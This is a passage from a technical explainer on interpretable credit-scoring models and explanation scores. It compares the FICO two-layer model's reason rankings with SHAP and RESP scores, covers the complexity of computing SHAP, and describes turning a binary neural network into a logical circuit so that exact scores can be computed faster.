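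The order of the subscales can change in the same way. Suppose an engineer raises the weight of ExternalRiskEstimate from 1.566 to 2.566, resets its bucket points so that every applicant's subscale score rises by 0.5, and lowers the second layer's constant by 0.5. No one's final risk changes, and all the constraints still hold. But this applicant's score for ExternalRiskEstimate is now 1.79, above Delinquency's 1.74, so ExternalRiskEstimate becomes the first reason for the refusal. The drawback of the rewritten version is that the subscale's risk no longer equals the probability of default judged from that feature alone. The training procedure, not the model's decisions, determines the ranking.

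### The later version and its accuracy

The 2021 version keeps the same structure and ranking. It adds full details of training, a second dataset and a longer comparison with other models. On the FICO data, Chen and colleagues split the applications into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the rest. These are some of the average accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two-layer model | 73.8% |
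| The same buckets and constraints without subscales | 73.6% |
| XGBoost on the same buckets | 73.2% |
| Best neural network on the same buckets | 73.1% |
| XGBoost on the original features | 70.9% |

Accuracy on the same buckets varied by about two percentage points from one part to another, so the first four models performed about equally well. The buckets seem to matter more than the choice of algorithm, since every method did better with them than with the original features.

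The second row is an ordinary scorecard with a logistic function that converts the total score into a probability. It has no subscale weights to favour some features over others, and a lender could rank its features by points lost. Adding the second layer improves accuracy by a negligible 0.2 percentage points. The team argues that the layer is useful because it splits the calculation into ten small models, each with a risk that a loan officer can inspect. That may well help someone who explores the whole model on screen, but the layer mostly causes problems for the list of reasons sent to an applicant.

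The system also offers an explanation that does not use the weights. For one applicant, it reports that the model predicts high risk for all 700 people in the data with an ExternalRiskEstimate of 63 or less and a revolving balance of at least 73 per cent of their credit limit. The algorithm finds such rules from the model's predictions alone, so this is a black-box explanation, even though the model's weights are open to inspection. The rules describe patterns in the model's decisions using about three features on average, but do not rank those features.

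The entry won a prize, but the judging shows little about the quality of its ranking. According to Chen and colleagues, the competition's judges received partial explanations of four cases and had to predict the model's outputs from them. They could not use the entrants' visual tools or check whether an explanation matched its model. FICO says the winning criteria were how useful the explanations were to a data scientist and how long they took to go through. FICO gave the team the FICO Recognition Prize after placing it first in a separate evaluation, whose criteria the team does not know.

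### Should lenders use models that need no added explanation?

Cynthia Rudin, a member of the team, draws a general lesson from the competition. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that when decisions seriously affect people's lives, developers should build models that people can understand instead of adding explanations to models that they cannot. An added explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing. Even when its predictions match the model's, it may use different features.

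Added explanations would still be worth having if understandable models were much less accurate, but Rudin considers this trade-off largely a myth for data with meaningful features. Rudin cites the FICO results and a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences. The list predicts reoffending in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors. The proposed reason is that many different models usually fit limited data almost equally well, and a large and varied collection of them (a "Rashomon set") probably includes a simple one, though there is no guarantee that anyone can find it. Rudin concedes that the search can take heavy computation and expert knowledge, and that companies earn money from models they keep secret. One proposed remedy is to forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an understandable one performs as well.

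Lenders may object that applicants would game a published model. Chen and colleagues reply that in a well-designed score, whatever improves the score should also reduce the risk. This is true of paying off debt but less clear for a feature such as months since the last inquiry, which an applicant can improve by waiting, without becoming more likely to repay.

The argument from imperfect copies is strong against stand-in models but weaker against scores. A SHAP score is not meant to reproduce the model's predictions, and it can be exactly correct for the quantity it is defined to measure. Rudin would call it a summary of the predictions rather than an explanation. The four-step ranking is also a summary. For the refused applicant above, it draws on only two of the ten subscales, which together supply 3.04 of the total of 8.86. An applicant who can see the whole model can discover this, but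 one who receives only the list is no better off than with an added explanation.

The most direct challenge to Rudin's position is *Unpacking the Black Box* by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), which studies a regulator who cannot take in a lender's whole model and sees only a short description of it. They show mathematically that requiring a simple model is worthwhile only if the lender's aims differ greatly from the regulator's, or if simplicity reduces accuracy only slightly. They then trained boosted trees, the kind of model that XGBoost builds, on more than 500 features of over 200,000 borrowers. Without constraints, the lender would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Restricting the lender to a linear regression on a few variables narrowed this gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse. When the regulator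 instead allowed the complex model but set limits on a description of its average behaviour, the gap fell to 0.9 points. When the description focused on the variables most related to group differences, the gap fell almost to zero and the predictions remained good.

These results show that a partial explanation can be good enough for a particular job even if it is unfaithful elsewhere, but not that it is good enough for giving reasons to a refused applicant. A regulator can close an approval gap without learning why the model refused any one person. The simple model in the comparison is also a weak baseline. On the FICO data, a plain logistic regression on the original features reached only 69.9 per cent accuracy, and bucketing the features raised it to 73.1. Blattner and colleagues gave their regression only a few variables, so it remains an open question how well a carefully built model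 like the two-layer one would do with 500 features.

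## The same loan refusals explained from inputs and outputs alone

Bertossi and colleagues' rebuilt credit model refused 1,020 applicants. For each refusal, they compared the reasons from the four-step ranking with those from two scores that need only the model's decisions. The two scores were SHAP and their own RESP, which they derived from theories of causation.

### From counterfactual causes to RESP

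A *counterfactual cause* of a refusal is a feature, together with a new value for it, such that changing that feature alone turns the refusal into an approval. Birthplace meets this definition for Alice, the customer who would have got her loan if she had been born in Luxembourg, although it is a poor reason for her refusal. The COUNTER score handles such cases by averaging over the values that the feature takes in the population:

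$$\text{COUNTER}(x,i)=L(x)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(X)\mid X_{-i}=x_{-i}\bigr]$$

Here *L* is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and the condition $X_{-i}=x_{-i}$ means that every feature except *i* keeps the applicant's value. For a refused applicant, the score is the chance of approval if feature *i* took a random value from the population. If one in 10,000 customers who otherwise match Alice was born in Luxembourg, and the bank approves only those, birthplace scores 0.0001. If half of the customers who otherwise match her have few enough inquiries for approval, inquiries score 0.5.

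Sometimes no single change reverses a refusal. Suppose Alice is 30 and the bank would still refuse her if she had no recent inquiries, but would approve her if she had none and were 35. The number of inquiries is then an *actual cause* of the refusal, and age forms its *contingency set*, the features that have to change first. Changing the contingency set must leave the refusal in place, since otherwise it would reverse the decision on its own. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined the *responsibility* of a cause as 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the size of its smallest contingency set. A counterfactual cause needs no contingency, so its responsibility is 1, while the number of inquiries has a responsibility of 1/2.

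RESP combines responsibility with the average over the population:

$$\text{RESP}(x,i)=\max_{\Gamma,\,w}\ \frac{L(x')-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(X)\mid X_{-i}=x'_{-i}\bigr]}{1+|\Gamma|}$$

In this formula, $x'$ is the application after the features in the contingency set $\Gamma$ have taken the new values $w$, and the model must still refuse it. The calculation begins with an empty contingency set, which gives the COUNTER score. If that score is zero, the calculation tries every set of one feature, then every set of two, and so on, stopping at the first size that gives a positive result. Bertossi (2023) later stated explicitly in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* that the final score is the highest among all sets of that size.

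For example, suppose a bank refuses anyone with either of two bad marks, half the population has each mark independently, and the applicant has both. Removing either mark alone still leaves a refusal, so both COUNTER scores are zero. If one mark is removed first, giving the other a random value leads to approval half the time, and dividing by two gives a RESP score of 1/4. The SHAP scores are 1/8 each. They add up to the difference between this refusal, counted as 1, and the average refusal rate of 3/4, whereas RESP scores have no fixed total. Unlike RESP scores for a refusal, SHAP scores can also be negative.

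Oddly, the stopping rule can raise a feature's score when the feature comes to matter less. Alice's birthplace scores only 0.0001 because a few Luxembourgers get the loan. If the bank began to refuse them too, birthplace would matter less, but the COUNTER score would drop to zero and the calculation would move on to contingencies. Suppose that Alice would still be refused at 35, but that at that age she would get the loan with half of all birthplaces. Birthplace would then score 0.25, which is 2,500 times its earlier score.

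### The published applicant again

Bertossi and colleagues published the full calculation for one applicant. Raising that applicant's ExternalRiskEstimate from 61 to 81 reverses the refusal, so the feature is a counterfactual cause, although it comes last of the three reasons in the four-step ranking.

Its COUNTER score depends on how many other values would also lead to approval. The published figures imply that a value in any bucket worth fewer than about 1.54 points would do so. If the rebuilt model spaces its buckets as the original does, every value above 70 would lead to approval, and the COUNTER score is the share of the population with such values.

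Months since the last inquiry is very nearly a counterfactual cause for the same applicant. It adds 0.8318 points, and moving it to a bucket that adds zero would cut the final risk to about 0.505, just above the limit. Unless some bucket has a negative score, the feature's COUNTER score is zero and it needs a contingency. Raising ExternalRiskEstimate by one bucket would probably work, because the applicant should still be refused at a risk of about 0.55, and a better inquiry record would then bring approval. But needing this contingency means the feature's RESP score can be at most one half. The penalty for a near miss is this sharp because the scores depend only on the decision. Bertossi and colleagues note that their definitions also work for a continuous output. Scoring the risk itself would give the feature credit for lowering it from 0.61 to 0.505.

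### Two versions of the population

Both scores require the model's expected decision over a population, and the team had to construct that population from a sample of applicants. One option is the product distribution, which treats the features as independent and so gives every combination of observed values some probability. A COUNTER score then takes little computation, because it requires only running the model once for each value of the feature and weighting the decisions by the values' frequencies. Exact SHAP scores are intractable in general under a product distribution.

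The other solution is the empirical distribution, which gives each record in the data equal probability and every unseen combination zero. It preserves the correlations between features. The expected decision when some features are known is the average of the model's decisions over the records that match the applicant on those features. The team's SHAP algorithm stops adding features once all the matching records have the same decision, since knowing more can't change the average. This made exact scores practical for up to about 30 features. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) later proved, in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, that computing exact scores under the empirical distribution is also intractable in the worst case.

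RESP fails under the empirical distribution because it needs records that match in all features but one. For 10,000 records and 30 features of ten values each, Bertossi and colleagues bound the chance that a random applicant has any positive RESP score with a contingency set of eight features or fewer. Their formula gives about 0.0002, though the paper prints a figure ten times smaller, apparently by mistake. The proof assumes that all combinations of values are equally likely. Real applicants resemble one another more than that, so matches are easier to find than the bound suggests. Still, near-identical records are rare enough in credit files to make the score useless.

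The team therefore calculated RESP with the product distribution and SHAP with the empirical one. This decision affects everything that follows.

### How far the three rankings agree

For each applicant, the team took the top four reasons from each ranking and measured their overlap by the Jaccard coefficient, the number of reasons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The coefficient is 0.14 if the lists share one reason and 0.33 if they share two. Lists drawn at random from the 23 features would average about 0.11.

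| Rankings compared | Average Jaccard coefficient | Applicants with at least one shared reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open-box and RESP | 0.276 | 86.8% |
| Open-box and SHAP | 0.213 | 88.5% |
| RESP and SHAP | 0.263 | not stated |

Bertossi and colleagues describe RESP as "very close" to the open-box ranking, which is hard to reconcile with a coefficient of 0.276. The RESP and open-box lists typically share one or two reasons. RESP is closer than SHAP to the open-box ranking on average, but SHAP shares at least one reason with it for slightly more applicants. Complete agreement was impossible in many cases because the open-box list takes at most two features from each of two subscales, and several subscales contain only one feature.

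RESP produced no explanation for 101 applicants, about a tenth of the total. To limit the computation, the team allowed contingency sets of at most one feature, so changing one or two features could not reverse these applicants' refusals. They probably include the applicants furthest from approval. If the averages count them as having no overlap, the coefficient for RESP and the open-box ranking is about 0.31 among the remaining applicants.

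The first reasons differ more visibly. Months since the last inquiry is the most common first reason in both the open-box ranking and RESP. ExternalRiskEstimate is the second most common with RESP but never comes first in the open-box ranking. With SHAP, the most common first reasons are ExternalRiskEstimate and the revolving balance as a share of the credit limit, and months since the last inquiry never comes first.

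The reasons RESP ranks first are also the most varied of the three. The team considers this an advantage because customers should receive individual explanations. But variety is weak evidence of quality, since a random ranking would be even more varied.

### Why inquiries never come first with SHAP

A feature's SHAP score is an average over the positions at which it can join the others. With *n* features, it can be written as

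$$\text{SHAP}(x,i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=0}^{n-1}\bar{c}_\ell(i)$$

where $\bar{c}_\ell(i)$ is the average change in the expected decision when feature *i* becomes known after $\ell$ others. The last term, with every other feature already known, is exactly the COUNTER score. If both scores used the same population, COUNTER would thus supply one of the 23 terms in each feature's SHAP score on the credit data.

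The first term is close to zero for the feature "months since the last inquiry". Bertossi and colleagues found that refusals and approvals in the test data are fairly evenly divided at every value of this feature, so knowing it alone hardly changes the expected decision. That can happen even if the model gives the feature a large weight, for example if people with no recent inquiries tend to have other factors that count against them.

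The later terms vanish because too few records still match the applicant. The test set has 1,975 applicants. If a quarter of the remaining records match the applicant on each further feature, only two remain after five features, and one of them may be the applicant. From then on, the expected decision is already the applicant's own, so adding another feature changes nothing. This removes the last term, COUNTER, which is what makes inquiries prominent in RESP. The few early terms that remain favour features that predict refusal largely on their own, such as ExternalRiskEstimate, which summarises other risk markers.

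With 23 features, every position counts for 1/23 of the weight in a SHAP score. The formula gives each medium-sized subset a tiny weight, but there are correspondingly more of those subsets: 705,432 different groups of 11 can come before a given feature, and only one group of 0. The team explains the low score slightly differently, saying that the first and last positions carry most of the weight because each medium-sized subset has so little. The shortage of matching records is enough to explain the low score without any difference in weights.

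A second experiment shows the same shortage in a more extreme form. The team took a dataset of 284,807 credit card transactions with 30 numerical features and set aside a tenth for testing. It drew a smaller sample from the rest, with equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate transactions, trained a logistic regression on that sample, and explained the 846 test transactions that the model flagged as fraud. The feature values were so precise that the team had to group them into buckets of equal size. RESP's first reasons hardly changed between 10 and 500 buckets, although the computing time rose from under four minutes to about 11 hours. SHAP's first reasons spread more evenly over the features as the number of buckets grew. With enough buckets, each value belongs to a single transaction, so the first feature added identifies the transaction and gets all the credit. Each of the 30 features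 is added first equally often, so their scores are all equal and can't be ranked. Using fewer buckets avoids this but slows SHAP's calculation, which exceeded the team's 24-hour limit at 100 buckets.

The team had no open-box ranking for the fraud model, even though it was a logistic regression. Its weights would have directly given a ranking of the features by points lost from the average.

### KernelSHAP and what it estimates

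Exact SHAP scores for the credit model took an average of 19.8 seconds per applicant, or more than five and a half hours for all 1,020. KernelSHAP took 0.78 seconds. It represents each altered application by a list *z* of ones and zeros, with a one for each feature that keeps the applicant's value. It then looks for the scores $\phi_i$ that best predict the payoff $v(z)$ by simple addition:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{z}\pi(z)\Bigl(v(z)-\phi_0-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

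Here $|z|$ is the number of features kept. The weight $\pi(z)$ is largest for applications that keep almost all of the original values or almost none. It is infinite when all or none are kept, which forces the formula to fit those two cases exactly and so guarantees completeness. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting the formula to all possible lists gives the exact Shapley values. With 23 features there are 8.4 million lists, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample. Its estimates approach the exact values as the sample approaches the full set, a property that *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) calls consistency.

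For 58 per cent of the applicants, KernelSHAP's top four had at most two reasons in common with the exact top four, and the average Jaccard coefficient was 0.44. Bertossi and colleagues attribute the gap to approximation. Some of it probably comes from a different payoff. The exact algorithm averages over people who match the applicant on the known features. By default, as Sarpong and Commey point out, KernelSHAP instead keeps the applicant's known values and fills in the rest from a reference population, whether or not those people match. The literature calls these the conditional and the interventional payoff:

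$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Conditional and interventional Shapley scores agree in general only when the features are independent. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates the difference with a model that outputs its first feature and ignores its second. If each feature is equally often 0 and 1 in the population, and the two match 90 per cent of the time, an input with both features equal to 1 has conditional scores of 0.3 and 0.2 and interventional scores of 0.5 and 0. A larger KernelSHAP sample would not close that gap. Van den Broeck and colleagues describe KernelSHAP as an attempt to compute scores for the empirical distribution, so someone comparing the scores could treat the difference as error.

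The KernelSHAP results also cast doubt on Bertossi and colleagues' conjecture that months since the last inquiry would rank higher with a richer population than the empirical distribution. KernelSHAP's default payoff, the interventional one, avoids the shortage of matching records because it can fill in any combination of feature values. When every other feature is known, it draws the last one from that feature's own frequencies, so the last term of the SHAP score is the same COUNTER score that RESP uses. Yet months since the last inquiry rarely ranked first with KernelSHAP either. If the team used the default payoff, the empirical distribution can't be the whole explanation for the low ranking. The SHAP score averages over all positions, which gives COUNTER only one twenty-third of the weight, and that alone may lower the feature's rank.

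### What the comparison can settle

The experiment changed both the score and the population, so when RESP and SHAP disagree about an applicant, the results can't show which change is responsible. Using RESP with the empirical distribution would have been pointless, but SHAP could have been estimated with the product distribution. The exact calculation is intractable, but averaging over random orders of the features gives an unbiased estimate. *shapr* (2025), a software package for conditional Shapley values, keeps adding groups of features to its sample until the estimated error falls below a chosen threshold. A similar check would have separated sampling error from real disagreement.

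The product distribution has its own problem, which affects the team's main example. The model would approve the refused application if ExternalRiskEstimate rose from 61 to 81 and nothing else changed. But the estimate summarises other risk markers, so few people with the same late payments and the same heavy use of credit would have an estimate of 81. The product distribution treats the features as independent, so the change counts in full even though the resulting combination is unlikely.

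Researchers disagree about whether that matters. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional payoff for almost all uses, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional payoff in risk management, because the interventional one tests the model on cases that never occur. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) favours the interventional payoff and rejects the conditional one whenever features are correlated. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on whether the scores should describe the model or the data. A bank that must say why its model refused someone needs scores that describe the model. This favours the interventional payoff and counts against exact SHAP with the empirical distribution, which can credit a feature the model ignores.

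There is also no benchmark of the right reasons, as Bertossi and colleagues acknowledge, and they treat closeness to the open-box ranking as a sign of quality. But in the same paper they criticize that ranking for ignoring what the applicant would have earned in other buckets. If RESP improves on the open-box ranking where the two differ, agreement between them is a poor measure of RESP's quality. An engineer can also change the open-box ranking by rewriting the model without altering any decision. Such a rewrite would leave the RESP and SHAP rankings unchanged, but it could raise or lower RESP's measured agreement with the open-box ranking.

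One could instead test each ranking by changing the feature it ranks first and checking whether this can reverse the refusal. RESP would do well on that test, but largely because it is defined to give high scores to features that can reverse the decision when changed. SHAP scores are meant to divide up the gap between the applicant's outcome and the average outcome, which RESP scores can't do because they have no fixed total.

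### Later work on the population and on RESP

Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, examined how much the choice of population can change a ranking when the score stays the same. They considered models with yes-or-no features and product distributions, in which the population is fully described by the probability that each feature equals 1. The SHAP score is then a polynomial in those probabilities. One of their examples is a model that accepts an application if at most one of three features is 1. For an applicant with all three at 0, the score of the third feature is

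$$\tfrac{1}{6}\,p_3\,(3p_1+3p_2-4p_1p_2)$$

If the first two features are each 1 for half the population and the third feature is 1 for three quarters, the third scores 0.25 and the others score 0.1875 each. If the third feature is instead 1 for a quarter of the population, it scores about 0.08 and the others about 0.15 each, so it drops from first place to last.

The team then tested a decision tree trained on California housing data with eight features. They estimated each feature's frequency from repeated samples of the data and let it vary within the margin of error. The polynomial takes its highest and lowest values at the corners of this region, so checking the 256 combinations of extreme frequencies was enough to find every possible change of order. For 10 of the 20 houses tested, the full ranking still depended on the frequencies when each sample contained 12.8 per cent of the data.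 The top three features were more stable, but they could still change for four houses when each sample contained 6.4 per cent. These results probably understate the problem, because the team varied only the frequencies and kept the features independent.

Cifuentes and colleagues left the same analysis of RESP for future work, but their three-feature example is small enough to work out by hand. No single change reverses the acceptance, so one other feature must change first, as a contingency, before changing a given feature can reverse it. Each feature's RESP score is therefore half the probability that it equals 1. The third feature scores 0.375 against 0.25 for the others in the first population, and 0.125 against 0.25 in the second, so RESP reverses its ranking between the populations, as SHAP does. RESP is less sensitive in one respect, because the third feature's score here depends only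 on its own frequency, while its SHAP score also depends on the frequencies of the other two.

Other research suggests the scores would disagree even without any difference in population. Azúa and Bertossi (2025), in *Alignment of Explanation Scores in Data Management*, studied scores for the database entries behind a query's answer, where removing an entry takes the place of changing a feature. They compared responsibility with the causal effect score, which resembles the Shapley value but gives every group of other entries equal weight. Among queries that never use the same table twice, they identified those for which both scores always rank the entries compatibly. For every other query of this kind, they can construct a database on which the rankings conflict. The setting is simpler than a credit model, but it isolates the choice of score, which the loan experiment did not.

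The SHAP payoff has also been criticized for reasons unrelated to estimation. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) point to classifiers for which exact SHAP scores rank a feature with no influence on the prediction above the features with the most influence. They assume the features are independent and uniformly distributed, so correlation can't be the cause. They attribute the problem to using the expected output as the payoff and propose other payoffs for the Shapley formula.

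RESP still takes a lot of computation when contingencies are necessary, because it may have to search many sets of features. Bertossi notes that even the simple version for yes-or-no features is intractable in general. Researchers have identified broad classes of models whose internal structure allows exact SHAP scores to be computed quickly. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020) lists the corresponding question for responsibility scores as open.

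## A small neural network turned into a logical circuit: the same scores, computed faster

In the loan experiment, the open-box and black-box rankings used different scores, so their disagreements could not show how access to the internals affected the rankings. Bertossi and León made a cleaner comparison by converting a neural network into a logical circuit and keeping the model, score and population the same. The circuit gave exactly the same SHAP scores as querying the network, about 110 times faster, not counting the time to build the circuit.

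The paper explains the conversion using a network with three inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when at most one input is 1. Suppose the input to explain is (1, 0, 0) and all eight possible inputs are equally likely. The output is 1, and the average output is 1/2. Learning that the first input is 1 lowers the expected output by 1/4, because the other two must then both be 0 for the output to be 1. If both are already known to be 0, the expected output stays at 1. The first input comes last in a third of the orders in which the inputs can be revealed, so its SHAP score is −1/4 × 2/3 = −1/6. Learning that the second input is 0 raises the expected output by 1/4, or by 1/2 if it comes last, so its score is 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, the third input also scores 1/3. The scores sum to 1/2, the difference between the output and the average output, as completeness requires.

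This calculation used all eight outputs. A network with 60 inputs has about 10^18.

### Hard even when the model is fully visible

Seeing the whole model does not by itself avoid this growth. Bertossi and colleagues proved that computing exact SHAP scores is #P-hard even for a classifier written out as a short logical formula. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting the inputs that satisfy a formula. If a problem is #P-hard, a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, and computer scientists generally believe that no such algorithm exists. ("Fast" here means that the running time grows as a power of the problem's size and not exponentially.)

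The proof uses formulas made of conditions like "feature 1 or feature 2 is 1", all of which must hold. These formulas are monotone because they contain no negations, so changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never make a satisfied formula fail. Finding one input that satisfies such a formula is trivial, since setting every feature to 1 always works, but counting all the inputs that satisfy it is #P-hard.

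Now explain the model's output for the input with every feature at 1, and let all 2^*n* inputs be equally likely. The output is 1, and the average output is the number of satisfying inputs, #*L*, divided by 2^*n*. By completeness, the SHAP scores sum to the difference between the two, so

$$\#L=2^n\Bigl(1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\Bigr)$$

A fast way to compute the *n* scores would therefore also be a fast way to count the satisfying inputs. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same argument works for any yes-or-no model and any input, with the model's output for that input in place of the 1. For the three-input network, the scores give 8 × (1 − 1/2) = 4, which matches the four inputs that contain at most one 1.

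A ranking needs only the order of the scores, but Arenas and colleagues proved that even the order can be hard to find. They studied formulas that accept an input if it meets at least one of a list of conditions, each requiring up to three features to be 1. Under a widely believed assumption, no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, can reliably decide which of two features has the higher SHAP score in every such formula. Nor can a fast algorithm guarantee an estimate of a score within a fixed percentage, although fast algorithms can estimate the number of accepted inputs that accurately.

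These results matter less for everyday rankings than they may appear to. When features are independent, anyone can estimate a SHAP score for a yes-or-no model by drawing random feature orders and inputs and averaging the changes in output, each −1, 0 or 1. About 74,000 draws are enough for an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, whether the model has 20 features or 2,000. The hard cases must therefore be scores that are extremely small or extremely close together.

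### Circuits that make averages easy

A logical circuit passes feature values through AND, OR and NOT gates to a single output. Arenas and colleagues show that exact SHAP scores are fast to compute if the features are independent and the circuit is *decomposable* and *deterministic*. In a decomposable circuit, the branches feeding an AND gate share no features. In a deterministic circuit, the branches feeding an OR gate can never both be 1.

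The example is a conference that accepts a paper if it follows the guidelines and either has a deep theoretical result or lacks one but has both a new framework and nice applications. These two alternatives exclude each other, so the OR gate is deterministic, and no AND gate uses the same feature in two branches. If each feature is present in half of all papers, independently, the acceptance rate can be computed by multiplying probabilities at each AND gate and adding them at the OR gate, which gives 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/8) = 5/16.

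The same arithmetic fails without these properties. The three-input network is equivalent to three conditions: the first and second inputs are not both 1, the first and third are not both 1, and the second and third are not both 1. Each condition holds for 3/4 of the population, and multiplying them gives 27/64. The true average is 1/2, because the conditions share inputs. The following circuit computes the same function and has both properties:

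$$(x_1\wedge\neg x_2\wedge\neg x_3)\;\vee\;\bigl(\neg x_1\wedge[(x_2\wedge\neg x_3)\vee\neg x_2]\bigr)$$

Here ∧ is AND, ∨ is OR and ¬ is NOT. The average is now 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/2.

Neither property helps on its own. An AND gate can always be replaced by an OR gate and some NOT gates, since "A and B" means "not (not A or not B)". Replacing every AND gate this way makes any circuit decomposable, because no AND gates remain to break the rule. A fast method for all decomposable circuits would then work on every circuit, including those for the hard formulas above. Similarly, replacing every OR gate with an AND gate and some NOT gates makes any circuit deterministic.

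The time needed to compute the scores therefore depends on how the model is represented as well as on whether it is open. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Its method scores every variable in one linear-time pass over certain weighted logical formulas, while the same task is #P-hard for the ordinary versions of those formulas.

### The algorithm, gate by gate

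The Shapley formula weights a group of known features only by its size, so the algorithm of Arenas and colleagues can combine groups of the same size. For each gate and each size ℓ, it stores the sum of the gate's expected outputs over all groups of ℓ known features. A gate with *m* features below it therefore needs *m* + 1 sums instead of 2^*m* separate expected outputs.

The algorithm works from the bottom of the circuit to the top, using a rule for each kind of gate:

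- **A feature.** The sum for ℓ = 0 is the probability that the feature is 1, and the sum for ℓ = 1 is its value in the input to explain.
- **NOT.** Subtract the sum below from the number of groups of size ℓ.
- **OR.** Add the sums of the two branches. Both branches must mention the same features, so a branch that lacks one first gets a harmless condition such as "*x*₃ or not *x*₃".
- **AND.** Combine the branches in every way that makes ℓ known features in total. For ℓ = 1, multiply the left branch's sum for one known feature by the right branch's sum for none, do the reverse, and add the two products.

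To score a feature, the algorithm does this twice, first with the feature fixed at 1 and then with it fixed at 0. For the first input of the three-input network, explained at (1, 0, 0), the sums are:

| First input fixed at | Part of the circuit | None known | One known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬*x*₂ ∧ ¬*x*₃ | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | *x*₂ ∧ ¬*x*₃ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | ¬*x*₂, with *x*₃ added | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
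| 0 | The OR of the last two | 3/4 | 2 | 1 |

In the first row, for instance, ¬*x*₂ and ¬*x*₃ each have the sums 1/2 and 1. The AND rule gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, 1/2 × 1 + 1 × 1/2 = 1, and 1 × 1 = 1.

The final step combines the top-level sums, which are the first and last rows. With γ for the sums when the feature is 1 and δ for the sums when it is 0,

$$\phi_x=(e_x-p_x)\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}\,(\gamma_k-\delta_k)$$

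where $e_x$ is the feature's value in the input and $p_x$ the probability that it is 1. The factor in front arises because an unknown feature contributes a mixture of γ and δ, in proportions set by $p_x$. Here the factor is 1/2, the differences are −1/2, −1 and 0, and their weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. The score is 1/2 × (−1/6 − 1/6) = −1/6, the same as before.

The number of steps needed to compute each score grows with the number of connections in the circuit times the square of the number of features. For 60 features, that is at most a few thousand steps per connection. The method also works for features with more than two values and for any product distribution.

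### From weights to gates

Bertossi and León start from a binary network, whose weights and signals are all 1 or −1, with −1 standing for 0. Each neuron flips the inputs that have negative weights, counts how many of the results are 1, and outputs 1 if the count reaches a threshold set by its bias. The first hidden neuron of the three-input network has weights −1, −1 and 1 and a bias of 0.16. It outputs 1 if at least two of these are true: the first input is 0, the second is 0, and the third is 1.

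The second hidden neuron outputs 1 if at least two inputs are 0, and the third does so if at least two inputs are 1. The output neuron outputs 1 if at least two of these conditions hold: the first hidden neuron is on, the second is on, the third is off. The second is on exactly when the third is off, so the last two conditions always hold or fail together and determine the output. The first hidden neuron therefore never affects the output, and the final circuit does not include it.

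The conversion has three stages:

1. Replace each neuron by a logical formula, working from the inputs to the output, and substitute earlier formulas into later ones. The formulas grow quickly, so a program called a SAT solver simplifies them along the way.
2. Turn the final formula into a *sentential decision diagram*, a graph that splits the possible inputs into cases that exclude one another.
3. Read the diagram as a circuit, with its choices as OR gates and its paired conditions as AND gates.

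The resulting circuit is deterministic and decomposable, and it can be reused for every input the owner wants to explain. The third stage is fast, but the first two can be very slow. The first takes exponential time in the worst case. The second takes time exponential in the formula's *tree-width*, which is low when few features interact directly and high when they all do.

### The housing experiment

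The main test used census data on 20,640 blocks of houses in California. Bertossi and León trained a binary network to predict whether a block's median house value was above average. They reduced the data to 13 yes-or-no features, such as whether the median income was above average, and gave the network one hidden layer of 13 neurons. Then they computed the SHAP scores of all 13 features for up to 100 inputs, treating all 8,192 possible inputs as equally likely.

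| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Build the formula (2,391 conditions) | 1.3 hours |
| Turn it into a circuit (18,671 nodes) | 0.83 seconds |
| Explain 100 inputs by querying the network | 7.7 hours |
| Explain 100 inputs with the circuit algorithm | 4.2 minutes |

They also ran the circuit as a black box, ignoring its gates. This gave the same scores but took longer than querying the network, which can process many inputs in one batch. The conversion alone therefore saved no time, and the speedup came from the algorithm that works through the gates.

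If time is proportional to the number of inputs, each explanation takes about 277 seconds by querying and 2.5 seconds with the circuit. After about 17 inputs, the time saved makes up for the 1.3 hours spent on the formula. For 100 inputs, the circuit is more than five times faster, even including the time to build it.

The two methods give identical scores, but the scores may not be sensible, because both methods average over many blocks that could not exist. Five of the 13 features record which of five location types a block belongs to, so exactly one of them is 1 for any real block. The uniform population gives equal weight to all 32 combinations of these features, and 27 of them are impossible, so about 84 per cent of the population in the experiment consists of impossible blocks. A product distribution would reduce the problem without removing it. Bertossi and León acknowledge that their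 population ignores dependence between features and leave the empirical distribution for future work.

### Did the saving need the internals?

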